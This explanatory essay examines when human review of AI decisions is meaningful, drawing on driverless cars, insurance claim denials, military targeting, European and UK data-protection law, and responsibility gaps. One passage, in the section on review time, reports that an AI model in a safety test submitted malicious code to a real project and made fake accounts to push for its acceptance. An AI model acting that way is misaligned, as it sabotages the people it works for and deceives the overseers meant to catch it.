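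Suppose a model that reads eye photographs is right on 80% of blurred photographs and 90% of those showing a rare disease, while human reviewers are right on 70% and 99%. A system that relied only on the model's confidence would refer the blurred photographs to reviewers first, which would make the results worse. A system trained by learning to defer would leave the blurred photographs to the model and refer the rare-disease ones, even though the model is more reliable on those than on the blurred ones.

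To learn this, the system needs many cases with both the right answer and the person's unaided answer, which few organisations record. The estimate can also go out of date, because a reviewer who used to see a mixture of cases and now sees only the difficult ones may tire sooner or do worse than their old record suggests.

### Remote guidance for driverless cars

A cleaning robot can stand still while it waits for an answer, but a car on a highway keeps moving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds between the company's cars and its remote staff abroad. At 65 miles an hour, a car would travel about 48 feet while a signal went there and back, and the person would also need time to look and think.

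Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, lets its cars drive themselves and ask people only for information. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of an unusual arrangement of traffic cones at a construction site. The car may ask a remote worker which lane the cones are meant to close. The worker can watch live video, rewind it and see a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. In complex situations, the worker can even propose a path. The car keeps assessing the road while it waits and can reject the advice.

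Waymo's remote workers advise its robotaxis, but the software has the final say, which reverses the rule that AI supports and a human decides. The workers also don't watch every car. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of them on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Only a specialist team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

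Critics doubt that the division is so clear. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that software can be "in charge" of driving while a person does some of it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that none of the seven companies it covered would disclose how often people help their vehicles. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on people.

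The companies also told the senator's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A January 2026 case in Austin, Texas, makes this hard to believe. According to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

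Waymo's software had its own problems with school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, and that Waymo had issued a recall in December. In this incident, however, the car stopped and sent the right question to a person, who made the mistake. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person never makes such a mistake. The worker was in Michigan, which makes the lack of an American driving licence a less likely explanation. The senator's report raises that possibility because Markey's office found that half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas and need only a local licence.

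Waiting behind the bus would have delayed the passenger by a minute or so, while passing it could have killed a child. A safer design would therefore require stronger evidence for passing than for waiting, such as the same answer from two people who can't see each other's answers.

Vehicles also need a safe response when no answer comes. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that a driverless truck from the company Aurora would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Simply stopping is not always safe, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out using the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box.

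### Waymo's safety record

Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The estimate covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers, a difference of 841 crashes over the full distance. Waymo raised the human figure to allow for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters.

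An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, supports the general result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

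These figures come from cars that can ask people for help, so they don't measure how safe the software would be without that help. The comparison is also with ordinary drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and sober, attentive drivers would be a higher standard to meet.

The study doesn't compare driverless cars with cars in which a person supervises the software. Such supervision is common in cars sold to the public, where the driver must stay alert and be ready to take over. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising wears down drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much. So adding a supervisor to each Waymo car wouldn't necessarily make it safer.

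### The freeway suspension

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The department had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had taken corrective steps, but the problem came back. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety".

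After California's ban, Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere else too. It had offered them in five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). City rides continued.

The 82% figure is consistent with the ban because Waymo's estimate for human drivers excludes freeways. A good record on city streets is weak evidence about high-speed roads, just as a threshold set in an office is weak evidence about a factory.

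A construction site was also Waymo's example of when a car might ask for help. Either the three cars drove into the closure without asking, or they asked and the answer didn't keep them out. If they didn't ask, more remote workers would not have helped. Referral can catch an error only if the machine flags the case as uncertain. Thousands of cars run similar software, so they may all misread the same kind of closure.

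### Deciding where the cars may drive

Driverless cars are a strong counterexample to the claim that a person must have the final say in every application that carries risk. A wrong manoeuvre can kill someone and no person approves each one, yet the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. Requiring approval would take them off the road. Waymo estimates that there would have been about 841 more injury crashes if people had driven the same miles.

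People still decide where the cars may drive. California's officials had time to look at several incidents together, notice that the earlier fix had failed, and withdraw permission until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Having people decide where the cars may drive fits the weaker Asilomar version of the principle, which requires only that people choose how and whether to delegate.

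But this kind of control works only after something has gone wrong, and only if somebody notices. A car in a construction closure is easy to see and crashes per million miles are fairly easy to count, but a wrong all-clear from eye-screening software is much harder to spot. A health regulator that wanted to supervise such software in the same way would have to look for the missed cases itself, for example by having specialists re-examine a random sample of the patients the software cleared.

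## When the human's decision is real and when it is a formality

A specialist who re-examines a sample of cleared patients can take as long as each patient needs, but most people who approve an AI's proposals have to get through a queue. If the queue is long enough, they have time to do little more than sign.

### How many cases one person can check

Suppose a reviewer has six working hours and 300 cases, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If a careful check takes ten minutes, the reviewer can check 36 cases and signs the other 264 without checking them. Checking all 300 carefully would take 50 hours, which would require nine reviewers working six hours each.

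This limits *d*, the share of the AI's wrong proposals that a person corrects. If the reviewer picks the 36 cases at random, those cases will contain about 12% of the errors, so even a reviewer who never misses an error in a careful check will correct only about 12% overall.

Reviewers can do better if they know which errors matter most. Suppose the AI proposes to reject 30 of the 300 applicants and accept the rest, and a wrongful rejection does far more harm than a wrongful acceptance. Checking the 30 rejections carefully takes the reviewer five hours, and the remaining hour allows about 13 seconds for each of the 270 acceptances. One person can therefore protect applicants from wrongful rejection but can hardly check the acceptances.

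An organisation that buys AI to save labour will be reluctant to pay for a careful check of every case, since that would use up most of the saving. Some reviewers also save themselves work. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. The records would have shown the AI's grades as human judgments.

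*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar shortage of time among people who use AI agents. An agent works through a long task in many steps, asking its user for permission along the way. It produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Users who keep approving its requests stop paying close attention, a problem known as "approval fatigue". Answering a request takes a second, but judging it may require knowing what the agent did in the previous 50 steps.

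People sometimes refuse under pressure. In July 2026, a software maintainer rejected malicious code that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted to a real project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The model had also made fake accounts to push for the code's acceptance.

### Insurance claims rejected in batches

In many American states, a doctor has to review a health insurance claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in March 2023, describes how the insurer Cigna did this. Software checked each patient's diagnosis against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for a given test. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went into a batch for a doctor to reject. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more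 than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that speed, 300,000 rejections take 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one doctor.

Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it handled routine tests that patients had already had, so nobody went without care. But the patients could still have to pay for the tests, and a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim hasn't read it, however simple the software is. A better defence is that some rejections don't need a doctor, because reading the patient's file changes nothing if the policy never covers a certain test for a certain illness. Cigna's doctors, however, were signing that a test was not medically necessary, which can depend on the patient.

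Policyholders sued, arguing that their plans promised a decision by a medical director and that signing a batch of rejections did not fulfill that promise. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, to go ahead, which means only that the argument was plausible enough to pursue.

At another insurer, UnitedHealth, the dispute is over how free employees were to disagree with the software. STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023) reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary set a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. UnitedHealth said the prediction was a guide and that the company did not base coverage decisions on it. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota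 let part of a lawsuit against the company proceed. If the report is right, giving these employees more time per patient would have made little difference, because they already knew what answer their managers wanted.

### A thousand targets in a day

The same calculation can be made for Maven, an AI-enabled military system from Palantir. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That averages about one target every 86 seconds.

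Each person may have had more than 86 seconds to decide on a target, because many people can work at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before. If one person needed ten minutes to check a target, 1,000 targets would take 167 hours. Twenty-eight people could do that in six hours each, and a large military headquarters can find that many. The pace of the strikes is a good reason to ask how many people checked the targets and for how long, but neither can be worked out from the pace alone.

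One of the strikes killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports that cite American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). As of November 26, 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so outsiders can't tell how much the software contributed.

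If outdated intelligence was the main cause, more time might not have helped. An analyst who spent an hour comparing a target with an old file would have found that they matched. Someone would have needed a recent picture or a source independent of the file to discover the mistake. If people ignored warnings, somebody had the right information, but those who could stop the strike either did not receive it or were not persuaded by it.

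Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, The Next Web reported. Even if a human made every final decision, we still wouldn't know what that person saw or how easily they could have refused.

### The AI Act and preparatory work

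The European Union's AI Act sets rules for systems it classes as "high-risk". National Law Review lists some of the areas involved, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
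- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop can be enough. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, has a stricter rule. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately.

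Article 14 is mostly about design, but a reviewer with a clear display and a working override button can still have 300 cases to finish by five o'clock. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. McClune complains that nobody explains how to do this or who the person is supposed to be. The Act sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case.

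Article 6(3) exempts a system in these areas from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. A system can qualify if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for unusual patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that turns scanned application forms into searchable text would plausibly qualify. The exemption never covers software that profiles people, so a tool that scores job applicants by personality or past performance remains high-risk even if a manager makes the final choice.

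The exemption for preparatory work makes sense for scanned forms, but it is risky if "preparatory" means only that the work comes before a human decision. The agent's advice in the Anthropic trial was also preparation, yet it largely determined what the analysts recommended. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The most useful test the guidelines could set is whether different preparation would have led to different decisions.

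None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems. The new date for AI built into products such as medical devices is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

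### When a score is already a decision

An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a benefit or an online loan. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing judgments about people's behaviour solely on automated processing.

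A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European regulators have held since 2017 that human involvement exempts a decision from the rule only if it is meaningful, "not a token review".

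Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently shut out those whose ratings stayed low. In August 2026, after complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for automating these decisions and for not telling drivers enough about them. The authority concluded that the decisions were fully automated, so it didn't have to work out how much human review would have been enough. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, as Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

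The harder case involved SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it merely supplied the score, while the lender made the decision. But the lender couldn't explain how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, she couldn't have got an explanation from either company.

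In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit bureau's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. In that case, a loan officer's signature does not change whether Article 22 applies, because the bureau already made the decision when it calculated the score.

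This fits the evidence on real authority, but "strongly" is hard to define. A loan officer who follows the score in 98% of cases may not be reviewing the applications, or may study each one and find that the score is nearly always right. Rijo reports that in February 2025 the court also held that companies must describe the procedure and principles they actually applied, and that a company withholding details as a trade secret must submit that claim to an authority or court.

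### Rejecting job applicants with a click

The United Kingdom has moved away from the EU's default. Since February 5, 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed most significant automated decisions, as long as the organisation gives people information about the decision and lets them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

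Human review therefore matters in two ways, as Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains. If a person meaningfully reviews a decision before it takes effect, the decision isn't solely automated and these rules don't apply. If the decision was solely automated, the person affected can ask for human review afterwards as one of the safeguards. An employer who wrongly believes that a manager's click counts as meaningful review may provide neither kind.

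ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* suggests that this mistake is common. The Information Commissioner's Office, then Britain's data protection regulator, asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. It looked at how employers use software that scores job applicants, and released its findings in March 2026 after dealing with more than 30 employers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Most of the employers thought they were using decision support, because managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward.

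In one of the regulator's case studies, the software marks each applicant red, amber or green, and the manager can also read their answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice studies the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator considers those rejections solely automated. So a manager can make real decisions about some applicants and token ones about others, even when using the same tool for the same vacancy.

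The distinction makes sense because the applicants who most needed a second opinion didn't get one. It also means an employer can't prove meaningful involvement by describing how carefully the manager worked on the shortlist.

In the same findings, the regulator rejects the defence that people designed the system and chose its settings, which might otherwise cover every automated system. It reasons that they did so long before anyone applied, so they couldn't have influenced the result for a particular applicant. This is stricter than the Asilomar principle, which lets people choose to delegate, but it still allows delegation. The employer can either have someone properly consider every applicant or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards.

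The regulator consulted on its wider guidance on the new articles until May 29, 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. A new body, the Information Commission, has since taken over the regulator's work.

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that they need time and permission to act on that view. The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. The government missed its deadline to respond and has made no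 commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

British public bodies already have a duty to take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before making a decision. In a 1970s dispute over whether Tameside council could keep its grammar schools, the country's highest court held that ministers have this duty. The law firm Browne Jacobson applies the duty to councils that use AI. A council that can't explain where important data came from, or whether they are any good, may struggle to show that it made its decision properly.

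The Tameside duty suits AI well because it concerns what the official did to learn the relevant facts, whatever tool they used. An official might breach it by stopping a family's benefit because of a fraud score of 87 without asking what the score is based on. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes how officials who trust a computer too much can effectively give up their own judgment, and treats how courts will respond as an open question. The duty binds only public bodies, not banks or private employers. Courts also leave officials a lot of room to decide how much inquiry is reasonable, and can step in only if somebody brings a case.

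### American rules on doctors and insurers

American law is more piecemeal. A 2025 Virginia law bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without some "human involvement", a requirement a judge might meet just by glancing at a score. Just Tech classes this requirement among the least demanding of its kind.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is much more specific and seems almost written in response to the Cigna reports. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do that, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Any AI an insurer uses in its reviews can't rely solely on data about groups of patients. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private insurance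 plans for older Americans, have also required decisions based on the individual patient's circumstances since 2024.

SB 1120 treats approvals and refusals differently, since it doesn't stop software from approving care. This makes review practical, as in the earlier example, because the professionals can spend their time on the refusals. It also gives the insurer a reason to approve borderline claims, since every refusal now takes a doctor's time. The law sets no minimum time for a review. California does limit how long an insurer may take over a request, so the only time limit in the rules pushes reviewers to go faster.

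The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that gives recommendations to health professionals as a medical device unless the software meets several conditions in a 2016 law. One is that the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software must not analyse medical images, so a program that reads eye photographs is a device even if a physician always makes the final decision.

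The FDA's guidance treats software for urgent decisions as failing the condition about independent review, because a professional is unlikely to have time to do the review. This is one of the few places where a regulator takes time directly into account. Software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options also used to count generally as a device. The agency relaxed this in January 2026, and now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

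That change is reasonable, since a second option invented only to satisfy a regulator helps nobody. But the FDA's condition concerns what the software lets a professional do, so a hospital can meet it even if nobody reads the basis for a recommendation. Showing reasons may also persuade people without helping them spot errors, as the melanoma experiment suggested. The British test depends on what the manager actually did with the red applicants. A product can therefore meet the FDA's condition and still make decisions that are solely automated under the British test.

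### Five conditions and how to check them

These laws differ in whom they bind and when, but they mostly look for the same five conditions. An organisation can check each of them, at least roughly:

| Condition | Where it appears | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | AI Act, Tameside duty, FDA condition | Do records show the reviewer opening the evidence behind the proposal? |
| Independence | Joint Committee, SCHUFA judgment | Do people decide differently if they can't see the proposal? |
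| Competence | AI Act, SB 1120, British regulator | How many planted errors do they catch? |
| Time | FDA guidance; otherwise mostly implied | How does the time per case compare with the time a careful check takes? |
| Authority to refuse | AI Act, British regulator | What happened to people who refused? |

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) sets a higher standard, defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. A doctor could meet all five conditions and still fail this standard by overruling good advice too often, as the clinicians did in four of the seven diagnostic studies. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

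Records of review time and opened files are easy to collect, but they can only show that a review was bad. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a case may have been studying it or doing something else.

The earlier warning about counting overrides applies to low rates too, which look like rubber-stamping to a critic and like a good product to the company that sells the software. Suppose three reviewers each handle 1,000 cases and overrule the AI in 20 of them, a rate of 2%:

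| AI's accuracy | Proposals that the reviewer overrules | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | The 20 wrong ones | 100% |
| 98% | 20 right ones | 96% |
| 80% | 20 at random, 4 of them wrong | 78.8% |

One of these reviewers is perfect, one only does damage and one might as well be rolling dice.

The override rate becomes useful once the organisation knows independently how often the AI is wrong. If an audit finds 100 errors in 1,000 proposals and the reviewer overruled only 20 proposals, the reviewer corrected at most a fifth of the errors. A regulator who asks for override rates should therefore also ask for the audit.

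A hospital can measure *d* directly by planting errors in the queue. If it mixes in 50 wrong proposals on old cases and its reviewers catch 40, their real rate for errors like these is probably between 67% and 89%. The hospital also needs old cases with right proposals, to measure how often reviewers spoil them. It needs more of these because spoiling is usually rarer. If reviewers spoil 4% of right proposals, 50 cases would include only about two spoiled ones. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the AI makes, because reviewers who catch absurd mistakes may still miss plausible ones.

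This doesn't work for decisions without a known right answer, such as whom to invite for an interview. An employer can instead assign the colours at random, as the Anthropic trial did with a coin flip. It takes old applications, shows each one as red to half of the managers and amber to the other half, and compares their decisions. If managers reject 90% of the applicants when they see red and 30% of the same applicants when they see amber, the colour determines the outcome for most of them. Some influence is legitimate, since the score may contain real information, but a gap that large would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the managers weigh up each applicant.

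Authority is the hardest of the five to test from outside. An override button is weak evidence of authority if overriding requires a page of written reasons while accepting takes one click, or if managers count overrides against the people who make them. Performance targets, such as the 1% target at UnitedHealth's subsidiary, are worth requesting, as are records of what happened to staff who often disagreed with the software.

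### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Ben Green's 2022 article, which Wilson and colleagues drew on in their account of humanwashing, reviews 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. According to Crick's summary, Green found that these policies often assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. Green therefore thinks the policies help agencies adopt flawed systems.

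This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. For example, a welfare agency might want software that flags possible fraud, and critics object that it makes too many mistakes. The agency answers that a caseworker will check every flag. That sounds reasonable and satisfies the rule, so the agency buys software it might have rejected if nobody were going to check the flags. The caseworkers then have a minute for each flag and miss most of the mistakes, as the experiments on reviewers suggest they would. Gaube and colleagues call the result an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

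The objection works best against rules that require only that a person be present. Defenders of oversight can reply that regulators no longer accept presence alone. When employers told the British regulator that their managers made the decisions, it looked at what the managers did and disagreed. Without Article 22, the French drivers would have had much weaker legal grounds for complaint. A rule that requires meaningful involvement gives people a way to challenge a token review, and the software would stay in use if the rule were abolished.

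Crick also cites Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who point out that people in these systems serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as explaining a decision or slowing it down. A caseworker who catches few mistakes may still be worth having if a family can ask them what happened.

This reply depends on enforcement. Uber was fined in 2026 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The fine concerned decisions made with no human involved, so it is little help against an agency where a caseworker signs everything. The British findings come from a few dozen employers. In a survey the regulator cites, 37% of 1,000 recruitment and personnel workers said they automated rejections entirely. Regulators probably never learn of most token reviews.

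Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. A small council could test its oversight without a clinical trial by planting 50 errors in the cases its caseworkers review one afternoon. If they caught ten, the council would know that its promise to check every flag offered little protection.

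The council would then have to improve the reviews, drop the software, or admit that the software decides. British law now leaves room for the third option, which would stop the council from reassuring people with a review that doesn't happen. It also needs far less staff time. If 15 of 300 people contest their decisions, one reviewer can spend ten minutes on each and finish in two and a half hours. But only people who object get a human decision. Those who don't know why their application failed, or who can't face another form, get none, and they may well be the people who most needed one.

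## Who is responsible for a decision made with AI

Besides a correct answer, a family that contests a refused benefit may want someone to blame if the refusal was wrong, or simply someone who has looked at their case and will stand behind the decision. Both are reasons to have a person decide, even if that person is no more accurate than the AI.

### The responsibility gap

With ordinary machines, we usually know whom to blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) uses the example of a candle. People who burn their house down with a normal candle are responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The manual for a more complicated machine tells operators what to expect, so they take on responsibility when they use the machine as described.

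This fails when a machine learns, because neither its programmer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case. One of Matthias's examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. A healthy patient who gets a cancer diagnosis is harmed, but the programmers did their best and everyone knew the machine's limits. Matthias argues that it is unfair to blame anyone for behaviour that nobody could sufficiently control, and calls this a responsibility gap.

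The number of errors a system will make is often predictable, even if the individual errors aren't. A clinic that uses software with a 1% error rate on 10,000 patients can expect about 100 errors. Matthias thinks such statistics don't help, since they guarantee nothing about any one case. But they seem relevant to responsibility, because we would blame a drug company for hiding a side effect that kills one patient in 1,000, even though it couldn't know which patient would die. Matthias accepts something similar in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a self-learning lift without proper warnings. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem.

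So somebody can usually answer for the decision to run the risk. That narrows the gap in responsibility, but there may still be nobody who deserves blame for this patient's wrong diagnosis.

### What a person needs in order to close the gap

Requiring a physician to approve each diagnosis seems to solve this, because every error then has a name attached to it. Matthias dismisses the idea for the lung software, since a clinic with an expert to check it wouldn't need it. That objection has aged badly, because hospitals now buy AI for experts they already employ. But a physician's signature still doesn't make it fair to blame the physician. For that, the physician has to meet roughly the same conditions as anyone else:

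- **Knowledge:** they knew the relevant facts, or should have.
- **Control:** what they did made a difference to the outcome.
- **Freedom:** they could have chosen otherwise.

Verdicchio and Perin (2022) argue in *When Doctors and AI Interact* that only humans can be responsible, because responsibility requires awareness of one's own capacity to decide. They also note that exceptional circumstances can excuse someone who breaks a rule.

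A radiologist who has plenty of time and overlooks an obvious tumour meets all three conditions. The reviewer with 300 cases and 72 seconds for each may lack the knowledge. The employees at UnitedHealth's subsidiary had little freedom, if the reports about their 1% target are right. The Cigna doctors are harder to judge because they knew almost nothing about the patients whose claims they rejected in 1.2 seconds, but they knew they hadn't read the files. They chose not to look, so they can fairly take some blame for signing. Whoever designed the batches deserves some too.

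Laws that require human oversight set much the same conditions for it, such as giving the reviewer information, time and authority. A reviewer who lacks these cannot check the AI well, and it is unfair to blame that person for the decision.

### The moral crumple zone

People often blame the human reviewer, even for a decision the reviewer barely controlled. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

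One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One pilot pulled the nose up, but recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. Another pilot tried to take over, but neither could feel what the other was doing with the controls.

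The warnings made things worse. Once the nose was far too high, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped warning of a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators listed training and the system's feedback among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus had already started to replace that type of sensor, though not on this aircraft. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover, so a person in the crumple zone can be at fault, but the term means that their share of the blame is larger than their share of the control.

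In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter, three years after a lower court had cleared them. Prosecutors had focused on poor training and a failure to follow up on earlier sensor flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, equal to a few minutes' revenue, and both said they would appeal. The court found the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. Taken literally, this finding is as one-sided as the headlines that blamed the pilots.

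Blame can therefore shift away from the nearest person, but in this case that took 17 years, a deep-sea search for the flight recorders and an eight-week appeal trial. A radiologist blamed for a missed tumour is unlikely to get an inquiry like that.

### Removing the dangerous options

Designers can prevent some mistakes by removing dangerous options from the screen. But each option they remove leaves the person with less choice, and someone without a choice is hard to hold responsible. Removing options in this way may therefore undermine one of the reasons for keeping a person in charge.

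*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people recruited online. Each watched ten videos from a self-flying delivery drone, which ran into trouble such as bad weather and handed control to them. They then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the group. It never removed the right action. In the tenth video, though, the drone crashed whatever people did, so that everyone experienced at least one crash.

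Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a series of statements. The statements covered the participants' own moral responsibility, that of the AI and its developer, whether the participants had caused the outcome, and whether they had known enough.

Only the people with a single action felt less responsible, and they also felt less knowledgeable and less like the cause of the crash. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. Ratings of the developer didn't differ significantly between groups. The paper's abstract reports no change in the AI's perceived responsibility, but the results include a difference between the groups with one and six options.

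In the drone experiment, people with one available action made better and faster decisions than everyone else, but those with two or four did no better than those with six. Leaving two options as a compromise preserved the feeling of responsibility without making the drone any safer.

People given only one action still had a limited final say because they could reject it, which they did in 22 of 700 decisions (about 3%). They had little choice, because rejecting the action couldn't save the drone.

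The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, yet people with several options felt more responsible than those with one. Perhaps appearing to have a choice was enough to make them feel that way. But they had also made more mistakes in the earlier flights and may have been thinking of those. The participants were amateurs, and no real drone was at risk.

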